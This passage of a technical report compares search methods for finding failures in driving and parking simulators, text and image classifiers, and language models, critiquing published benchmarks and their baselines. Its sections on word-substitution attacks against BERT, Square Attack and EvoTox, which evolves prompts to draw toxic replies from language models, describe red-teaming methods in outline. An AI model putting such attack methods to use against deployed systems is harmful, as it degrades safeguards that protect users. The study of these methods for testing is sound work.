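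Deeper also had a head start over the outside tools. A tenth of its starting roads came from an earlier five-hour search, and on each of these more than half of the car had left the lane. Moghadam and colleagues added them after finding that purely random starting roads seldom led to severe failures within a reasonable search budget. The outside tools' figures come from the published competition results. The comparisons among Deeper's own new algorithms are fairer, but none of them involves random search.

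Finding more failures did not mean finding more varied ones. In both experiments, every Frenetic run scored higher for diversity than every run of Deeper's new algorithms. But the diversity score averages each failure's distance to the failure least like it, so a single outlier can raise the score. Nine identical failures and a tenth at a distance of 10 from them get the same score as ten failures that are all 10 apart.

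**Parking with help from a classifier.** *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (Sorokin, 2024) tested a method called NSGA-II-SVM on an automated parking system and included random search in the comparison. Each test had the same three settings as in the earlier parking experiments. NSGA-II-SVM alternates between two phases. It first uses NSGA-II to breed tests for several generations. It then trains a classifier on every result so far, draws 30 new tests from the region where the classifier predicts failures, runs them in the simulator, and starts the next round of breeding from the best tests found.

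The older rival, NSGA-II-DT, uses a decision tree as its classifier. A decision tree splits one setting at a time, so its predicted failure regions are boxes, which can include a lot of space where nothing fails. A support vector machine can draw a curved boundary. After about 1,000 simulations, averaged over ten runs, the methods had found these numbers of distinct failures:

| Method | Distinct failures |
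|---|---|
| NSGA-II with support vector machine | 93 |
| NSGA-II with decision tree | 69 |
| Random search | 28 |

This seems to contradict the earlier parking experiments of Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, in which random search covered the failures better than NSGA-II, but the two studies defined distinct failures differently. In the earlier one, failures were distinct if their settings were far apart. In the newer one, they are distinct if their scores (the distance to the pedestrian and the car's speed at that moment) fall in different cells of a 50-by-50 grid. A search that concentrates on a small range of settings can still fill many of those cells. The classifier may also have helped by spreading new tests over the whole predicted region.

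The experiment can't show how much the genetic algorithm contributed, because it didn't include plain NSGA-II. It also left out the simplest use of the classifier, which is to draw tests at random, train the classifier on them, and then draw more tests from the region it predicts. With only three settings, this simpler method might have worked nearly as well.

**Replacing simulations with predictions.** Such a classifier is a surrogate, a fast model that approximates something slower. In *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023) classified 14 papers by how they use surrogates. Eight used them to calculate fitness faster, three to guide the generation of new tests, and three to choose individuals, for example for the first generation.

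Surrogates make it harder to define an equal budget. One simulation of a satellite system took about 84 minutes, so 1,000 tests would take about 58 days. Compared with that, the time to train a surrogate hardly matters. If a simulation takes a second, training can take longer than running the tests it saves. Counting only real simulations leaves out training time, so the surrogate looks efficient in both cases. Some researchers measure a method on a fast system and then estimate how long it would take on a slow one, which assumes that the surrogate would be equally accurate on both.

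Nejati and colleagues also tried to replicate two of their own earlier studies, one on an industrial driver-assistance system and the other through three years of an annual competition between testing tools. They concluded that results depend on the context a method runs in and that the field needs to reconsider its evaluation metrics. They recommend standard metrics, shared benchmarks and experiments across several systems and simulators. Success on one parking system in one simulator doesn't show how often a method will work.

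Splitting the search in two worked better in a more recent driving comparison. CoCoMagic, which Yousefizadeh and colleagues built to compare two versions of a driving system, evolves one population of scenarios and another of changes to them, such as adding a pedestrian or altering the weather. A complete test needs both, so the program scores each individual together with partners from the other population. On Interfuser, a driving system tested in CARLA, CoCoMagic found more distinct and severe differences between versions than the baseline searches did, across a wide range of search budgets. The advantage may depend on the search space being too large for a single population to search well.

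### Attacks on text and image classifiers

The most systematic comparison on text, by Yoo and colleagues, is dated because it used small classifiers that predate today's language models. It held the word lists and filters constant and changed only the search method. The attacks replaced words until a classifier gave the wrong label, and each query was one call to the classifier.

Greedy search tries every permitted replacement of every word, keeps the single best change, and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best texts at each step, eight in this comparison. A faster method first deletes each word in turn to find which words affect the score most, then replaces words in that order. The genetic algorithm, by Alzantot and colleagues, had a population of 60 and ran for at most 20 generations.

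These are the results against BERT with replacement words from WordNet, a dictionary of related words. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search method | Long business reviews | Short film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking words by deletion | 54.3%, 238 | 54.0%, 40 | 46.7%, 30 |
| Greedy | 63.2%, 1,480 | 59.4%, 69 | 49.6%, 19 |
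| Beam search, eight texts | 67.3%, 9,674 | 65.8%, 303 | 52.6%, 49 |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1%, 8,257 | 65.6%, 1,063 | 52.2%, 250 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9%, 28,971 | 65.4%, 2,078 | 51.9%, 975 |

Across the 15 combinations of classifier, dataset and word list, the genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11. Its success rate was higher in only one and tied in two. Some of the differences are tiny. On the film reviews in the table, for example, beam search was ahead by one review out of 500.

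In Yoo and colleagues' full results, the genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than plain greedy search in 10 of the 15 combinations, but it always needed more queries, about 3 to 15 times as many. The comparison is closer than their summary suggests, where they write that the genetic algorithm often does worse than simple greedy methods in both success and speed. Whether the extra success is worth the queries depends on the budget. When they limited the number of queries, both the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm lagged behind on the two kinds of review.

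The number of queries each method needs explains part of the pattern. If a text has W words and each word has T possible replacements, greedy search makes on the order of W² × T queries, because it goes through all the words again for each change. Beam search multiplies this by the number of texts it keeps. The genetic algorithm's mutation picks one word, tries all its replacements and keeps the best, so the total is on the order of generations × population × T, which doesn't depend on the length of the text. The genetic algorithm used fewer queries than beam search in four combinations, all involving the long reviews, but it was less successful in all four.

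Why does greedy search do so well? Yoo and colleagues suggest that the scores may be approximately submodular, meaning that a replacement helps less the more replacements a text already has. If S is a set of replacements, S′ is a larger set that contains it, and x is one more replacement, then

score(S + x) − score(S) ≥ score(S′ + x) − score(S′).

In that case, a replacement that helps late in the search must also have helped at the start, so greedy search gains nothing by accepting a temporary loss. The refund fault that requires three settings at once is the opposite case, because each setting doesn't help until the other two are right. Greedy search gets stuck on that problem, and a population or large mutations can help.

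On the long reviews in the table, greedy search and beam search also changed fewer of the words (4.8 and 4.5 per cent) than the genetic algorithm (6.7 per cent), ranking words by deletion (9.4 per cent) or the particle swarm (9.7 per cent). These figures cover only texts that every method attacked successfully. Texts with fewer changes generally stayed closer in meaning to the original, so beam search produced slightly more tests and also better ones.

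Alzantot and colleagues had reported that their genetic algorithm was 45 points ahead of a simpler search. The later comparison used different filters and classifiers, so its figures don't contradict theirs, but most of the apparent advantage of having a population disappeared against a stronger competing method.

A simpler method has also worked well against image classifiers. Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, keeps one altered picture and uses no population or crossover. At each step it changes the colours in a square at a random position, and it keeps the change if the classifier's score for the correct label gets worse relative to the others. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. The attack needed considerably fewer queries than the best earlier black-box attacks it was compared with.

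Its designers call this random search, but in this report's terms it is a hill climber with random proposals, because it uses earlier scores. Much of its advantage comes from the squares, because changing a whole patch affects an image classifier more reliably than changing scattered single pixels. GenAttack's coarse grid relies on a similar idea. For images, choosing changes that suit the classifier may matter more than evolving them with a genetic algorithm.

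### Language models

EvoTox, the toxicity-testing tool by Corbo and colleagues, is also closer to a hill climber than to Holland's genetic algorithm, because it keeps only one prompt and continues from its best variant. In a comparison published in 2025, it provoked more toxic responses than random search, collections of known toxic prompts and existing attacks. The largest effect size against random search was 1.0, which means that every EvoTox run in that case beat every random one. Its overhead averaged 22 to 35 per cent.

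This is good evidence for using the scores of earlier responses, but it doesn't test crossover or a population. With the same resources, random search would also get about a third more prompts, although that is unlikely to matter where the two sets of results don't overlap.

Hyun and colleagues used crossover in their search over metamorphic relations. They compared four evolutionary algorithms with random search on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, for classifying sentiment and summarising text, and repeated each search 30 times. All four algorithms did better than random search in every combination of model and task. The effect was large in all four combinations for the single-score genetic algorithm and MOEA/D, and medium in some combinations for the other two algorithms.

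The random baseline was at a disadvantage, though. The final score gives equal weight to provoking failures and using few tokens, but according to the published procedure, random search keeps whichever test suite provokes the most failures, regardless of how many tokens it uses. A fairer baseline would keep the suite with the best combined score.

The p-values also look too good. If two methods have 30 runs each and every run of one beats every run of the other, the exact p-value is

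2 / C(60, 30) ≈ 1.7 × 10^−17.

Hyun and colleagues report p-values as low as 2 × 10^−48. Thirty runs can't produce values that small, so the calculation must have treated many results from the same run as independent. That doesn't reverse the ranking, but it makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

The results also suggest a simpler method that the study did not test. Three alterations, replacing letters with digits, adding a random word and swapping in synonyms, appeared among the top 20 suites for every algorithm, model and task. Only about a third of the genes in the evolved suites combined several alterations, even though there are far more possible combinations than single alterations. A tester could try each of the 240 single alterations on 50 texts, which takes 12,000 altered texts, and build a suite from the best alterations. Each evolutionary search scored about 120,000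 suites per run, using stored answers for repeated questions. If the simple ranking did almost as well, most of the evolutionary search would be unnecessary.

MOEA/D outperformed the other algorithms but took much longer to run. On sentiment classification, it needed roughly 13 to 19 hours per run, compared with 4 to 6 for the others. On summarisation, the difference was nearly tenfold. Under an equal time limit, the runner-up, the single-score genetic algorithm, might well have come first.

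### A test with known answers

In most comparisons, nobody knows which failures the searches missed. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *TESTNAV* by using search spaces small enough to test completely. They altered inputs in four ways, each at six strengths including zero, which gives 6^4 = 1,296 combinations. For pictures, the alterations were noise, blur, brightness and pixelation. In other benchmarks, they altered pairs of questions that a model had to compare, and programming tasks from the HumanEval and MBPP collections.

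Each combination has two scores, one for how much the model's performance drops and one for how closely the altered inputs resemble the originals. Arif and colleagues ran all 1,296 combinations, so they knew the exact Pareto front. They measured what share of the front each search had found after every new combination, and averaged that share over the run. A search that finds the front early scores close to 1, while random order should score about 0.5.

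TESTNAV uses NSGA-II. The methods it is compared with use the lower of the two scores as a single score. One is a greedy search that changes one strength by one step at a time and restarts when it gets stuck. Another is a genetic algorithm with the same crossover, mutation and population size as TESTNAV. The table gives averages over ten runs, and the labels after the commas are measures of resemblance.

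| Benchmark | Size of front | TESTNAV | Greedy | Genetic, one score | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, SSIM | 27 | 0.704 | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Pictures, KID | 27 | 0.686 | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| Question pairs, chrF | 13 | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.693 | 0.526 |
| Question pairs, BERT-F1 | 12 | 0.651 | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 20 | 0.729 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.502 |
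| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 17 | 0.730 | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| MBPP, chrF | 24 | 0.697 | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 30 | 0.690 | 0.751 | 0.631 | 0.490 |

The first row, 0.704 against 0.510, gives the most favourable impression. TESTNAV came first in three of the eight rows, greedy search in three and the single-score genetic algorithm in two. Averaged over all rows, they scored 0.69, 0.67 and 0.66 respectively, and random search scored 0.51. On average, using earlier scores clearly helped, but the choice among the three methods made little difference. Within single rows, the best and worst of the three differed by 0.02 to 0.22.

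Arif and colleagues attribute the pattern to the breadth of the front, since a Pareto method keeps a spread of trade-offs while a search on a single score heads for the middle. This explanation fits the pictures and most of the smaller fronts, but not the last row, where greedy search won on the largest front.

The tuning also favoured TESTNAV. Arif and colleagues tried 64 settings ten times each on all eight rows, a total of 5,120 runs, using the same benchmarks as the comparison. They then ran the single-score genetic algorithm with the settings that had worked best for TESTNAV, although that algorithm might have done better with its own settings.

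In a separate experiment, searching only for the largest drop in performance scored between 0.185 and 0.384 on this measure, worse than random order. Searching only for inputs that resembled the originals, and ignoring failures, scored between 0.612 and 0.771, about as well as TESTNAV. This is presumably because many of the best trade-offs are mild alterations that cause small drops. The measure is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method to find the most serious failures.

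The budgets were also large for such a small space. TESTNAV had to run between 36 and 89 per cent of all combinations to find the complete front, and at the upper end a tester might as well run them all. A search would be far more useful with seven alterations at six strengths, which would give 279,936 combinations, but checking its results against a known front would be much harder.

### Where each method won

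These results differ mostly because of how common the failures are, whether single changes raise the score, and how long one test takes.

| Method | Conditions under which it did best | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | Failures are fairly common and the tester wants them spread over the whole space | Coverage of parking and digit failures |
| Greedy or beam search | Single changes raise the score by themselves, and trying them all is affordable | Short texts, three TESTNAV rows |
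| Ranking words first | Long texts and a budget of a few hundred queries | Business reviews |
| Hill climber with well-chosen changes | Large changes to one test often help | Square Attack |
| Single-score genetic algorithm | A graded score, interacting changes and no need for the full range of trade-offs | Two TESTNAV rows |
| Evolution strategy that keeps parents | A long run from good starting tests | Lane-keeping with five hours |
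| Pareto search | The tester wants the range of trade-offs | Altered pictures |
| Search with a surrogate | Slow simulations and few settings | Automated parking |

A tester can use a small part of the budget to find out which conditions apply. In the refund example, the genetic algorithm's first generation is already 50 random conversations. If several of them fail, random search may be enough. If none fails, the tester can take the best of the 50 and flip its 20 features one at a time. If several flips raise the score, greedy search is the obvious next step. If none does, the features may matter only in combination, or the judge's scores may be too coarse to show progress. A genetic algorithm can help only if the problem is combinations. The check uses 70 of the 1,000 conversations, and the next search can reuse all 70 as starting tests.
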